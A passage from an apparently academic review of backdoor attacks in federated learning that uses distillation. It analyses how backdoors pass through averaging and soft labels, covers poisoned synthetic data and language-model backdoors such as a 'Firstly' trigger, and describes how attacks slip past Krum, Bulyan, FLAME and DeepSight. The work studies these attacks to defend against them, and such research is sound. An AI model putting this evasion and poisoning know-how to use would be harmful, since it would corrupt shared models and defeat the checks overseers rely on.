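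On a triggered picture $x'$, the student's logits change by $J(x')P\bar\Delta$, compared with $J(x')\bar\Delta$ for the averaged model. The student responds to the trigger just as the averaged model would if the distillation data detect every direction that affects the logits for $x'$, and does not respond at all if they detect none of them.

Distillation on ordinary pictures may fail to transfer much of a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor relies on neurons that are active only when the grey square is present. Small changes to those neurons' parameters don't affect the logits for pictures without the square, so the student cannot learn the changes from those pictures. Noise might activate some of these neurons, and the changes would then affect the logits.

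A standard FedDF student starts from the averaged parameters instead of $w_t$. Within this approximation, if the clients have equal amounts of data, the student already matches the averaged logits, so distillation does not change any backdoor that averaging introduced.

The result is also relevant to systems in which clients send only predictions. If the student starts from the broadcast parameters, it can learn the detectable part of the average update from those predictions. In Roux and colleagues' experiments, the student and clients did not share a starting point because the server restarted the student from random parameters in each round.

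### An example with two parameters

In a small example, a model with two parameters and one output, $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$, starts at $\theta=(0,0)$. The first number in each input represents the ordinary content of a picture, and the second represents the trigger. Three honest clients each move the parameters by $(1,0)$ and a malicious one moves them by $(1,4)$, so the average update is $(1,1)$. On the triggered input $(1,1)$, the honest models output 1, the malicious model outputs 5, and the averaged model outputs 2.

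If the distillation data contain only the input $(1,0)$, all four teachers output 1. The student's weights end at $(1,0)$, and it also outputs 1 on the triggered input, so it does not have the backdoor.

The student now also trains on the input $(1,0.1)$, a picture that slightly resembles the trigger. The honest models output 1 on it and the malicious model outputs 1.4, so the average is 1.1. Only $\theta=(1,1)$ fits both inputs, so the student eventually learns as much of the backdoor as parameter averaging would have given it.

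It does so slowly. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss and a step size of 0.5, the first step takes the student to $(1.05,\,0.055)$. The second parameter then takes about 260 steps to reach 0.5 and about 900 to reach 0.9. A server that ends distillation once clean accuracy stops improving might do so long before then.

### Where the approximation fails

The approximation holds only while the clients' models stay close to $w_t$, so long local training can make it inaccurate. When Zhang and Chen moved their teacher further from the shared start, the student at first learned more, because the teacher had learned more, but beyond a certain distance the student learned less. The choice of optimiser also matters, because Adam scales each parameter's update separately, which can move the student along directions that do not change its outputs on the data.

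Models with different architectures have no average update to project, so the derivation doesn't cover what a FedDF student learns from clients outside its own group. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some transfer is possible without shared starting weights, but their experiments tested preferences in language models.

Distillation can also transfer much more than averaging does, so a server's operator should not assume that it always transfers less. In one of Fenoglio and colleagues' tests, ten participants fine-tuned a language model on mathematics problems. Averaging their LoRA matrices raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over the original model, while distillation on unrelated number sequences raised it by 22 points. This is not quite the comparison in the derivation, because the test averaged the two LoRA matrices separately, which is different from averaging their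 products.

### A test in a federation

Fenoglio and colleagues also appear to be the first to test subliminal learning in a federation. Twenty clients trained from a shared global model and sent the server only their logits on random inputs, which it distilled into the next global model. The global model reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, half a point below FedAvg, and 56.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, about ten points below FedAvg.

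The choice of inputs made a large difference, as the derivation predicts. CIFAR-10 accuracy never exceeded 22 per cent when all clients used the same set of images made of independent random pixels. Blurring these images raised it to as much as 63 per cent.

In a separate test with language models, three participants each had a different preference, for cats, pasta or maple trees. Each wrote 40,000 number sequences, and a coordinator trained one shared model on all of them. The shared model acquired all three preferences, each 94 to 95 percentage points stronger than in the original model. Each preference therefore passed almost completely into the shared model through unrelated data, even though only one of the three participants had it.

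That result makes it more plausible that a single client could pass on a backdoor. But a preference, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger, and the coordinator pooled the participants' text instead of averaging their predictions. All the participants were also honest, and Fenoglio and colleagues list malicious ones among the cases that still need study.

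## Experiments with backdoors in federated systems that distil

Several teams have tested backdoors in complete federated systems, with malicious clients and many rounds of training. In some of these experiments, a backdoor survived ensemble distillation and reached the clients. Few experiments separate the parameter, prediction and data routes, so it is hard to tell how the backdoor got there.

### Malicious clients in FedDF and FedRAD

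Fang and Chen tested FedDF, an ensemble distillation method, as a defence against backdoors. Earlier studies had used distillation to remove backdoors from single models, so it seemed plausible that FedDF would do the same for a federation. Fang and Chen also tested FedRAD, a variant that gives less weight to clients whose predictions are rarely the median.

Fang and Chen's federation had 20 clients with unequal data, and four of the clients were malicious. The server picked clients at random each round, so the number of malicious ones varied. Fang and Chen trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and a larger one, ResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. They compared three attacks: DBA, which divides the trigger among several clients; Neurotoxin, which is designed to make the backdoor last; and their own F3BA, which directly alters a small share of the model's weights and adapts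 the trigger to them.

On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded against both FedDF and FedRAD. On Tiny-ImageNet, DBA and Neurotoxin faded as training went on, and only F3BA persisted. Fang and Chen show the success rates as curves, without exact figures.

The fading on Tiny-ImageNet is poor evidence that distillation removes backdoors, because DBA also failed there against plain FedAvg, which doesn't distil. F3BA had a success rate of 99 per cent against plain FedAvg on both datasets after 100 rounds, so it did not need distillation to spread.

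The paper is inconsistent about where the student started, so it is unclear whether distillation passed on any of the backdoor. In an equation in the main text, the student starts from the previous round's global model. If Fang and Chen ran that version, parameter averaging played no part, and the whole backdoor came through the clients' soft labels. According to the appendix, however, the server first averaged the parameters as in FedAvg and then distilled, which is how Lin and colleagues designed FedDF.

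The appendix is more likely to be right. Without an attack, FedDF reached 70.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to FedAvg's 71.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues' students were at least five percentage points less accurate when they started from the previous global model instead of the average, so the gap would probably be larger if Fang and Chen had done the same.

If the student did start from the average, it probably had the backdoor before distillation began. The experiment would then show that distillation failed to remove the backdoor, which is a weaker finding than showing that distillation spread it. Distillation may have added very little to the backdoor, because the server used clean images from the same datasets as the clients, and in Hong and colleagues' tests such images passed on little of a backdoor.

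In *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025) used 30 clients, of which 20, 40 or 60 per cent were malicious, and repeated every experiment five times. Their defence, RKD, filters out suspicious models, averages the parameters of the rest and then distils those remaining models into the average. They report attack success rates below 17 per cent for RKD, and higher rates for FedDF, FedRAD and a third distillation method, FedBE.

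They also removed parts of RKD to see what each contributed. Without the filters, distillation alone defended reasonably well against DBA when 20 per cent of the clients were malicious, but much worse at 40 per cent. It failed against F3BA at 60 per cent. With the filters but without distillation, the attack success rate stayed low but accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. So in RKD, the filters stop the backdoor and distillation mainly improves accuracy.

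Alharbi and colleagues argue that distillation without filters carries backdoors into the global model. Their results are compatible with this, but their student also starts from averaged parameters, so the backdoor could have arrived through those parameters instead. They also caution that when the clients' data differed extremely, some of the comparison systems had low attack success rates only because their models no longer worked.

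### Malicious clients that share only predictions

A federation in which clients never upload parameters is a better test of the prediction route. Li, Wu and Wang (2023) ran such a federation in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, mainly for comparison with a different attack. Their system follows FedMD, including the initial training on labelled public data, and runs for 50 rounds. The public data came from foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. GPT-4 wrote the texts and DALL-E made the images, with 10,000 examples for each task.

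The tasks were SST-2 (sentences labelled positive or negative), AG-News (news items in four topics) and CIFAR-10. In the small federation, five clients took part in every round. In the large one, the server picked five of 50 clients each round. The clients' architectures differed slightly.

Li and colleagues compared two attacks. In the first, ordinary attack, a single malicious client adds triggered examples with false labels to its private data. To help this attack, the researchers also put correctly labelled triggered examples in the public data, so that the malicious client's predictions on them would reach the other clients. In the second attack, every client is honest, but a fifth of the public examples outside the target class contain the trigger and are labelled as the target class. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over all clients, when the clients had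 similar data.

| Task | Clients | No attack | One malicious client | Poisoned public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5 | 19.1 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| AG-News | 5 | 0.9 | 80.3 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 79.5 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 98.1 |
| AG-News | 50 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 79.4 |

The averages cover all five clients, including the malicious one. Even if the malicious client's own model responded to every trigger, the other four must have averaged at least 79 per cent on SST-2 to bring the overall figure to 83.1, and at least 75 per cent on AG-News. These four received no parameters from the malicious client, and their training on the public data had taught them the correct answers for triggered texts. The malicious client's predictions were therefore enough to give them a backdoor.

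The average success rate of 19.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 may not reflect any transfer, because one model with a success rate of 86 per cent and four at the ordinary error rate of 2.3 per cent would produce the same average.

Li and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the models and tasks explains the difference between the text and image results. The text clients may also have been easier to influence because they all used DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, and so started with mostly the same weights.

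It may seem surprising that one client in five could prevail over the other four. The server averaged logits, however, so a very confident model could have counted for more than a fifth. The effect could also have built up over the 50 rounds. In the rough model from earlier, with one client in five backdoored and a fraction $r$ of the target's probability surviving local training, the probability levels off at

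$$p_\infty = \frac{0.2}{1-0.8\,r},$$

which exceeds one half if $r$ is above 0.75. Li and colleagues did not measure which effect was at work.

In the large federation, the malicious client took part in only about one round in ten, and its attack failed. The average of 0.1 per cent on SST-2 is so low that the malicious client's own model cannot have had a working backdoor when Li and colleagues measured it. Those runs are therefore weak evidence about whether predictions can spread a backdoor.

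The success on text also depended on triggered examples in the public data. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have both a fully controlled client and a public dataset that already contains the trigger. They did not test the ordinary attack with trigger-free public data.

A newer attack targets prediction sharing directly. *Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026), from Harbin Institute of Technology, Chongqing University and Griffith University, presents FD-DBA as the first backdoor attack designed specifically for federated distillation. The malicious clients imitate the distillation step locally while preparing the backdoor and divide an optimised trigger among themselves. According to the abstract, the attack has high success rates with both similar and dissimilar client data, works across architectures, preserves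 clean accuracy and withstands robust aggregation. The abstract does not give specific success rates, the datasets, the share of malicious clients or the aggregation rules.

FD-DBA makes it more plausible that a backdoor can spread through predictions alone, including on images if the experiments used them. The result's significance depends largely on whether the distillation data contained triggers. If it did, the result would extend what Li and colleagues found on text. If not, it would be the first sign that a minority of clients can pass on a backdoor through their predictions on ordinary inputs.

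### Poisoned distillation data and honest clients

The last column of the table shows that a federation can acquire a backdoor without any malicious client if an attacker compromises the foundation model that produces the public data. The attack worked about as well in the large federation as in the small one, or better, because every client trains on the same poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time when the poisoning rate was 5 per cent instead of 20.

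Exchanging logits then helps the backdoor persist. Training on clean private data weakens it in each client, but all the clients' logits on triggered public examples are still skewed towards the target class, so their average is too. When the clients train to match that average, they relearn part of the backdoor.

When the clients' image data differed, the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about five percentage points in both federations. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop of that size.

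Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, moved the attack to a system much like FedDF. The server trains an initial model on synthetic data from the foundation model, sends it to the clients and reuses the same data for distillation in every round. The distillation loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(q(x),\, y\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big),$$

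where $y$ is the synthetic example's label, $q$ and $\bar p$ are the student's and the ensemble's probabilities at temperature $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. Standard FedDF has no label term. Here the server also trains on false labels whenever an example is poisoned.

For comparison, Li and colleagues again ran an ordinary attack from a malicious client. They strengthened it by enlarging the client's update and adding pictures containing the trigger to the distillation data. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with ten clients for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. All clients took part in every round and had similar data.

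| Dataset | Architectures | No attack | Malicious client | Poisoned synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One | 2.0 | 40.6 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Several | 2.3 | 33.0 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | One | 0.3 | 63.9 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Several | 0.3 | 29.3 | 88.1 |

When the server instead picked a random subset of a larger group of clients, the ordinary attack's success rate never exceeded 8.1 per cent, while the attack using poisoned synthetic data succeeded at least 81.6 per cent of the time.

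The runs with several architectures help test whether the backdoor spreads through predictions, because in those runs a malicious client's parameters reach only the student that shares its architecture. The ordinary attack was weaker there, especially on CIFAR-100, but it still had some effect. If one of the ten CIFAR-10 clients was malicious and its own model responded to every trigger, the other nine would still have responded to about 26 per cent of triggers on average, compared with 2.3 per cent without an attack. Parameter averaging could account for part of this, because some of the nine may have had the same architecture as the malicious client.

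Li and colleagues don't specify how they labelled the triggered pictures in the ordinary attack. The labels were probably correct, because false labels would have helped spread the backdoor even when the malicious client was absent, and the ordinary attack had almost no effect in the larger federations.

They also separated the two uses of the synthetic data, in federations of ten clients with CIFAR-10:

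- With poisoned data for the initial model and clean data for distillation, the backdoor was strong at first, then faded to about 10 per cent as the honest clients trained on their own pictures.
- With clean data for the initial model and poisoned data for distillation, the success rate rose slowly and reached 80 per cent after about 40 rounds.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a controlled test of distillation in a federation. In the first case, every client began with the backdoor, the students started from averaged parameters, and the distillation data contained no triggers. Distillation did not preserve the backdoor under those conditions. The result suggests that trigger-free distillation data offer some protection, although this case did not test a single malicious client that renewed its backdoor in every round.

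In the second case, no teacher had the backdoor at the start, so it must have come first from the false labels. The clients' predictions could reinforce it only after the clients had received the contaminated global model, but they appear to have contributed substantially from then on. In runs where the initial data were also poisoned, raising $\alpha$ above 0.6, which gives more weight to the false labels and less to the ensemble, lowered the success rate from about 85 to 65 per cent. Li and colleagues did not test $\alpha=0$, the setting that corresponds to FedDF.

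No client sends a malicious update in this attack, so defences that look for such updates had little to detect. On CIFAR-10, with ten similar clients and one architecture, the attack still succeeded 93.4 per cent of the time against Krum, a rule that keeps only the update most similar to the others. Pruning, which removes suspicious neurons after training, was usually the most effective of the seven defences, but on images it never reduced the success rate below 60 per cent.

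### Distillation data from a generator

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of distillation. The server removes clients whose updates look suspicious, then distils the average logits of the remaining clients into a "clone" of the global model. The distillation data come from a generator that the server trains using those logits, so a backdoor could also reach the clone through the data.

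In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 20 per cent of the 50 clients were malicious, and half of all clients took part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify aeroplanes with a trigger as horses. The attackers poisoned only 1.25 per cent of their data, which kept their updates similar to those of honest clients. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 86 to 97 per cent of triggered pictures, depending on which of ten training settings the clients used. With the DROP defence, the average success rate across those settings was 1.93 per cent.

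Syros and colleagues think distillation stops these subtle attacks, and warn that their defence may fail against them without it. If the filter removed none of the teachers, about five of the 25 in a round would be backdoored. Hong and colleagues had found that synthetic images transferred several backdoors almost completely from a single teacher. Distillation may have worked better here because the 20 or so honest teachers outweighed the malicious ones.

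Other explanations are possible. The server gives the generator a small set of clean starting images, which could keep the trigger out of its output. The server also tracks suspicious clients from round to round and can exclude them, so fewer than five malicious teachers may have remained. The description of the method doesn't specify the clone's starting parameters. If they are random, distillation blocked the backdoor at least partly by discarding the averaged parameters. Syros and colleagues add that subtle attacks remain hard to stop when the clients' data differ.

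One-shot systems such as DENSE also distil an ensemble without real data. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) places a later method, Co-Boosting, in the same family. Neither method seems to have any published backdoor tests. The results from DROP are not enough to predict how they would perform, because DENSE has neither a filter nor clean images to guide its generator. On the other hand, a backdoor in a one-shot system has no later rounds in which to build up.

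The experiments also leave out federations that fine-tune language models to write text. Li and colleagues' text experiments involved only classification, so they could not reveal effects like those Fu and colleagues found when a student learns from its own answers.

### The missing control experiment

None of these experiments measures how much of a backdoor a minority of clients can pass on through their predictions on trigger-free inputs. To measure this, researchers would need to train a freshly initialised student by distillation on trigger-free data and vary the share of backdoored teachers.

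The basic experiment takes little compute. Researchers could train ten client models on ten sets of private data, then train a backdoored version of each. By choosing one version per client, they could use the same 20 models to build ensembles with anywhere from zero to ten backdoored teachers. They would distil each ensemble into a randomly initialised student and measure the student's clean accuracy and attack success rate. The student of ten clean teachers provides the baseline attack success rate, since it will sometimes predict the target by mistake.

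Hong and colleagues' single-teacher tests suggest what to expect when every teacher is backdoored, but it is unknown how the success rate changes between zero and ten backdoored teachers. It might stay near the baseline until most teachers are backdoored, or one or two might be enough to raise it. The result may also change if the server averages probabilities instead of logits.

A second set of runs could test each route within FedDF separately. In a simulation, the researchers know which clients are malicious, so they can leave those clients out of the parameter average but keep them as teachers, or the reverse.

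| Student starts from | Teachers | What the attack success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Honest clients | Ordinary mistakes |
| Random parameters | All clients | Transfer through predictions alone |
| Average of honest clients | All clients | Transfer through predictions with related starting weights |
| Average of all clients | Honest clients | What remains of an averaged backdoor after distillation from honest teachers |
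| Average of all clients | All clients | The combined effect, as in standard FedDF |

These runs should first cover a single round, before the honest clients can pick up the backdoor from the global model. Repeating them over many rounds would then show how much of the backdoor survives the honest clients' training, which is the fraction $r$ in the rough model. Syros and colleagues found that the number of passes each client makes over its data strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, so researchers would need to fix that number while varying the share of backdoored teachers.

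## What defences that inspect updates can and cannot see

Defences that inspect updates check whether any are too large, too far from the others or pointing in an unusual direction. Whether this protects a distilled model depends on how the backdoor reaches that model and whether the server uses the check's results to choose its teachers.

### What the main rules measure

Norm clipping looks only at the length of an update. If it exceeds a limit $c$, the server shrinks the update to that length:

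$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\Big(1,\; \frac{c}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Big).$$

This stops a client from dominating the average by sending an enormous update, but it does not change the update's direction.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, introduced Krum, which measures how close an update is to its neighbours. If the server expects at most $f$ of the $n$ clients to be malicious, it gives each update the score

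$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \|\Delta_k - \Delta_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_k$ contains the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates. It then keeps only the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

The distance between two updates combines the differences across all parameters, so a large change in one parameter can have little effect on it. Suppose a network has a million parameters, each of which typically differs by 0.001 between two honest clients. The Euclidean distance between their updates is then about 1. Changing a single parameter by 0.5, which is 500 times the usual difference, increases the distance only to about 1.1.

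*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) proposes Bulyan, which adds a check on each parameter to a rule such as Krum. Bulyan applies the rule repeatedly until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median. With 20 clients and $f=4$, it selects 12 updates and averages four values per parameter. It needs at least $4f+3$ clients.

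Sign voting counts how many clients' updates would increase each parameter and how many would decrease it. In Robust LR, the version Fang and Chen tested, the server moves a parameter against the average update if the vote is too close. With 20 clients and a required margin of 8, a parameter needs a vote of at least 14 to 6 to move in the direction of the average update.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) groups the clients' models by the angles between them and discards those that point in unusual directions. The server then clips the remaining updates, averages them and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that is left. Nguyen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee detecting every backdoored model, because an attacker controls both the length and the direction of its updates.

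Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, also examine predictions. The server runs each client's model on 20,000 random inputs $s$ and computes, for every class $i$,

$$D_{k,i} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{s} \frac{p_i(s;\, w_{t+1}^k)}{p_i(s;\, w_t)} ,$$

where $p_i(s; w)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives to class $i$. A client that has trained on many pictures labelled "truck" tends to give "truck" a higher probability even on noise. The server groups clients using these ratios, the angles between their updates and the changes to their final layers. It considers a model suspicious if the changes to its final layer are concentrated on a few classes. It then discards groups with too many suspicious models and clips the other updates.

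The designers of these rules had parameter averaging in mind. The last column of the table is an inference from how each rule works.

| Rule | What it measures | What it does | Teachers it leaves for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Length of each update | Shortens long updates | All clients, with clipped models if the server chooses |
| Krum | Distance to the nearest updates | Keeps one update | One client |
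| Bulyan | Distances, then individual parameters | Averages central values | The $n-2f$ selected clients |
| Sign voting | Agreement on each parameter's direction | Reverses disputed changes | All clients |
| FLAME | Angles and lengths | Discards outliers, clips, adds noise | Clients that pass the filter |
| DeepSight | Predictions on random inputs, final-layer changes, angles | Discards suspicious groups, clips | Clients that pass the filter |

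Bulyan gives less protection when a server distils from an ensemble of client models. Its check on individual parameters produces a new model, but the ensemble needs the clients' own complete models, so a server that distils from the 12 selected models skips that check.

### Results against backdoors

Fang and Chen tested Bulyan against their F3BA attack in their 20-client federation. They configured the server for at most four malicious clients. The table gives the results after 100 rounds as percentages.

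| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.3 | 10.4 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 61.2 | 25.7 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 61.0 | 80.9 | 22.7 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 56.8 | 88.9 | 19.0 | 100.0 |

With two malicious clients, the CIFAR-10 model may have had no backdoor. Its attack success rate was about 10 per cent, and a clean model would score the same if the triggered test pictures included real members of the target class, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so a clean model would score only about 0.5 per cent on such a test. The success rate there rose from 1.1 per cent after 50 rounds to 10.0 per cent after 100, so the backdoor may still have been growing.

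Bulyan failed with four malicious clients, although the server had allowed for that many. Limiting how far malicious clients can move each parameter can evidently still let a backdoor through. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) had already shown in *A Little Is Enough* that small changes within the normal spread of honest updates can carry one. Bulyan also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 when there was no attack, to 61.0 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent for FedAvg.

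F3BA also got past sign voting and DeepSight. It changes too few parameters to affect many of the votes, and DeepSight's groups were unreliable because the clients' data differed so much.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a theory of why defences like these fail. They describe a backdoor by the distance between the expected honest and malicious updates,

$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb E[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb E[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\| .$$

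Rules that discard outliers or limit each client's influence work when $\delta$ is large. When $\delta$ is small, there is less to undo, so removal methods such as fine-tuning the global model on clean data work. Any outlier rule that lets the model learn must accept some updates, so a backdoored update with a small enough $\delta$ will pass. Experiments are needed to test whether such an update is strong enough to affect the global model.

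Fenaux and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. They assumed an attacker that knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. The table shows how many malicious clients the attacker needed against each rule, with and without fine-tuning afterwards, with attack success rates in brackets.

| Rule | Alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 (90.5%) | 4 (67.9%) |
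| Krum | 1 (97.3%) | More than 8 (26.9%) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6%) | More than 8 (13.7%) |

They count an attack as successful only if it reaches 50 per cent, so a defence that they call undefeated can still fail fairly often. Fine-tuning also needs clean, labelled data (they used 2,000 images), and a FedDF server has only unlabelled inputs. Distillation also retrains the model after averaging, but it cannot replace fine-tuning because its soft labels come partly from the malicious client.

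Attackers who know less are easier to stop. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Multi-Krum reduced the success rate of one crude attack on CIFAR-10 from 65.2 to 2.9 per cent, but only from 63.7 to 56.7 per cent for an attack that limits the size of its updates. The paper's own filter kept the success rates of all three attacks on CIFAR-10 below 5 per cent. These results suggest that inspection can be useful, although the paper's text and table disagree on some figures and none of the attacks had been adapted to the new filter.

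### Four situations with no visibly malicious update

There may be no visibly malicious update because the clients do not send parameters at all. In FedMD, Cronus and FedDistill, for example, clients send predictions instead, so the server has no parameter updates to inspect, although it can still compare the predictions.

In FedDF, a malicious client may send parameters that lie within the range of honest clients' parameters. Inspection then often misses the backdoor, because the lengths, distances and angles it measures reveal little about how the model responds to the trigger. The parameters do determine that response, so inspecting them could in principle expose the backdoor. Distillation does not cause this problem, since the same update would also pass inspection under FedAvg.

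Mixed architectures make inspection harder because rules such as Krum and Bulyan can only compare updates from models with the same architecture. To tolerate one malicious client, Krum needs at least five such updates and Bulyan at least seven. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with three architectures, only two or three clients of each kind took part in a typical round, too few for either rule. Comparing the models' outputs might still work, because all the models predict the same classes.

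A server can also detect a malicious client and exclude it from the parameter average, but still use its model as a teacher. This could easily happen by mistake because FedDF averages parameters in one step and queries the models in another. If a developer replaces the average with FLAME and changes nothing else, the discarded models remain in the ensemble. Inspection works here if the server applies it before distillation and removes the client from both steps, as in the filtering defences of Alharbi and colleagues and of Syros and colleagues. A server that clips updates should likewise distil from the clipped models. FLAME's noise weakens a backdoor in the averaged model, but teachers without noise might train the backdoor back in.

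Finally, every client may be honest but have poisoned data. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Ten clients fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Vicuna or Llama 2 language models to answer questions. When 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned and spread across the clients, the attack success rate was between 93 and nearly 100 per cent. The ordinary word "Firstly" was about as effective a trigger as artificial strings. Even with 2 per cent poisoned data, the success rate exceeded 70 per cent.

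Zhao and colleagues explain this by the way small, consistent changes accumulate. Let $\hat v$ be the direction from the average update of the clean clients to that of the affected clients. They split the global update $\Delta$ into a part along $\hat v$ and the rest, and define the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\|^2}{\|\Delta - \mathrm{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\|^2} .$$

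The ratio rises quickly, peaks and then declines. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples cause little error, so the affected clients' updates resemble the others again. A server that started inspecting updates then might find nothing unusual, even though the model already had a backdoor. The server also could not use the ratio to detect the backdoor, because calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected.

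In the experiments, Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept the attack success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but a third defence, FoundationFL, did not. All three became much less effective once most clients were affected. These results are more limited than the abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against dispersed poison, since they show that whether inspection works depends on how widely the poison has spread. If every client has the same share of poisoned data, comparing updates fails in principle, because no client differs from the rest.

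In principle, inspecting updates also fails to catch poison in the server's own distillation data. The server trains on this data after it has examined the updates, and all the clients then start the next round from the same contaminated model.

### The argument that distillation defeats inspection

The argument for a special danger from distillation has four premises:

- A student can acquire a backdoor from a teacher's predictions alone.
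- A minority of backdoored teachers is enough.
- Rules that inspect updates do not examine predictions.
- A client can have an effective backdoor without sending an unusual update.

If all four are true, a global model can acquire a backdoor through distillation that inspection did not detect.

Single-teacher tests by De Muri and colleagues, among others, support the first premise, but only for some triggers and some distillation data. A server with clean images from the clients' domain may avoid the problem.

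The claim that a minority of clients is enough to spread a backdoor has the weakest support. One client in five was enough in Li and colleagues' text experiments, but their public data contained triggered examples, and no experiment has tested the claim without them.

Clipping, Krum, Bulyan, sign voting and FLAME do not examine a model's predictions, but in DeepSight the server inspects them along with the parameters.

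Rieger and colleagues dispute that an effective backdoor can remain inconspicuous. A strongly trained backdoor makes the attacker's update stand out, so the server can discard it, while a weakly trained one has a negligible effect because honest clients outnumber the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues' attacks show that a well-informed attacker can sometimes avoid both outcomes, even without distillation.

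Distillation could also weaken the dilemma, which assumes that a client's influence depends on the size of its update. If the server averages logits, a backdoored model that contributes little to the parameter average could affect the soft labels much more, because clipping limits its logits only indirectly. This matters mainly when the distillation data contain the trigger, or something similar enough to activate the backdoor.

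The main objection to this argument is that a server holding the clients' models can test them directly. In FedDF and DENSE, the server can run every model on any input before choosing teachers, so it has no reason to rely on parameters alone.

This objection is correct about what the server can do, but the server does not know the trigger, and a backdoored model classifies ordinary pictures correctly. DeepSight's random inputs give clues about the labels a client trained on but do not show whether any trigger works, and the F3BA attack got past that test. A dormant backdoor would pass even a test with the right trigger, because it becomes active only in the student model.

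In FedDF, the server can test the clients' models, so it could in principle catch a backdoor, but having the models does not give it a reliable test. When clients keep their models and send only predictions, the server has no models to test. The argument that distillation poses a special danger is strongest for these systems, because an attacker has no model update to disguise.

### Secure aggregation

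A server may also be unable to inspect updates because it has deliberately given up access to them. With secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its parameters and the other subtracts it. Client $k$ sends

$$y_k = w^k + \sum_{j>k} r_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} r_{jk} ,$$

and the random numbers cancel when the server adds up all the messages. Suppose three clients have the values 2, 3 and 7, and their secret numbers are $r_{12}=50$, $r_{13}=-20$ and $r_{23}=8$. They send 32, −39 and 19. The sum is 12, as it would have been without the masks, but the separate messages do not reveal the original values.

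Real protocols choose masks that make each message look completely random. If some clients disconnect, the server can still recover the sum by using pieces of the secret keys that clients have shared with one another (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020, *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*).

This conflicts with update inspection because rules such as Krum have to compare individual updates. BREA, proposed by So and colleagues, is a partial solution. Clients divide their updates into encoded shares and use these to calculate the distances between updates. The server uses the distances to exclude outliers and then receives only the sum of the remaining updates. In a test with 40 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, BREA converged about as quickly as FedAvg. But the amount of communication and computation grows with the square of the number of clients, and the theoretical guarantee applies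 only when clients have similar data.

Other rules also allow some privacy. Fenaux and colleagues note that clients can prove their updates are within a length limit without revealing the updates. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME that runs on hidden updates. *Giskard* (2026) is a more recent proposal for combining robustness with private aggregation.

None of these methods, including BREA, gives the server the separate client models that ordinary ensemble distillation requires. Using the averaged model in their place would help little, because its outputs match the average of the clients' outputs only when distillation would bring little improvement.

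Systems that share predictions could use secure aggregation more easily. In FedMD or FedDistill, the server needs only the average prediction for each public input, which it can calculate from a masked sum. It would then see neither parameters nor individual predictions, so it could not filter out suspicious clients as Cronus does. It would also need proof that each client had sent valid probabilities. Without that proof, a malicious client could shift the average as far as it liked, for example by sending a value of 100 for "truck".

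## Defences that act on predictions or on the distillation step

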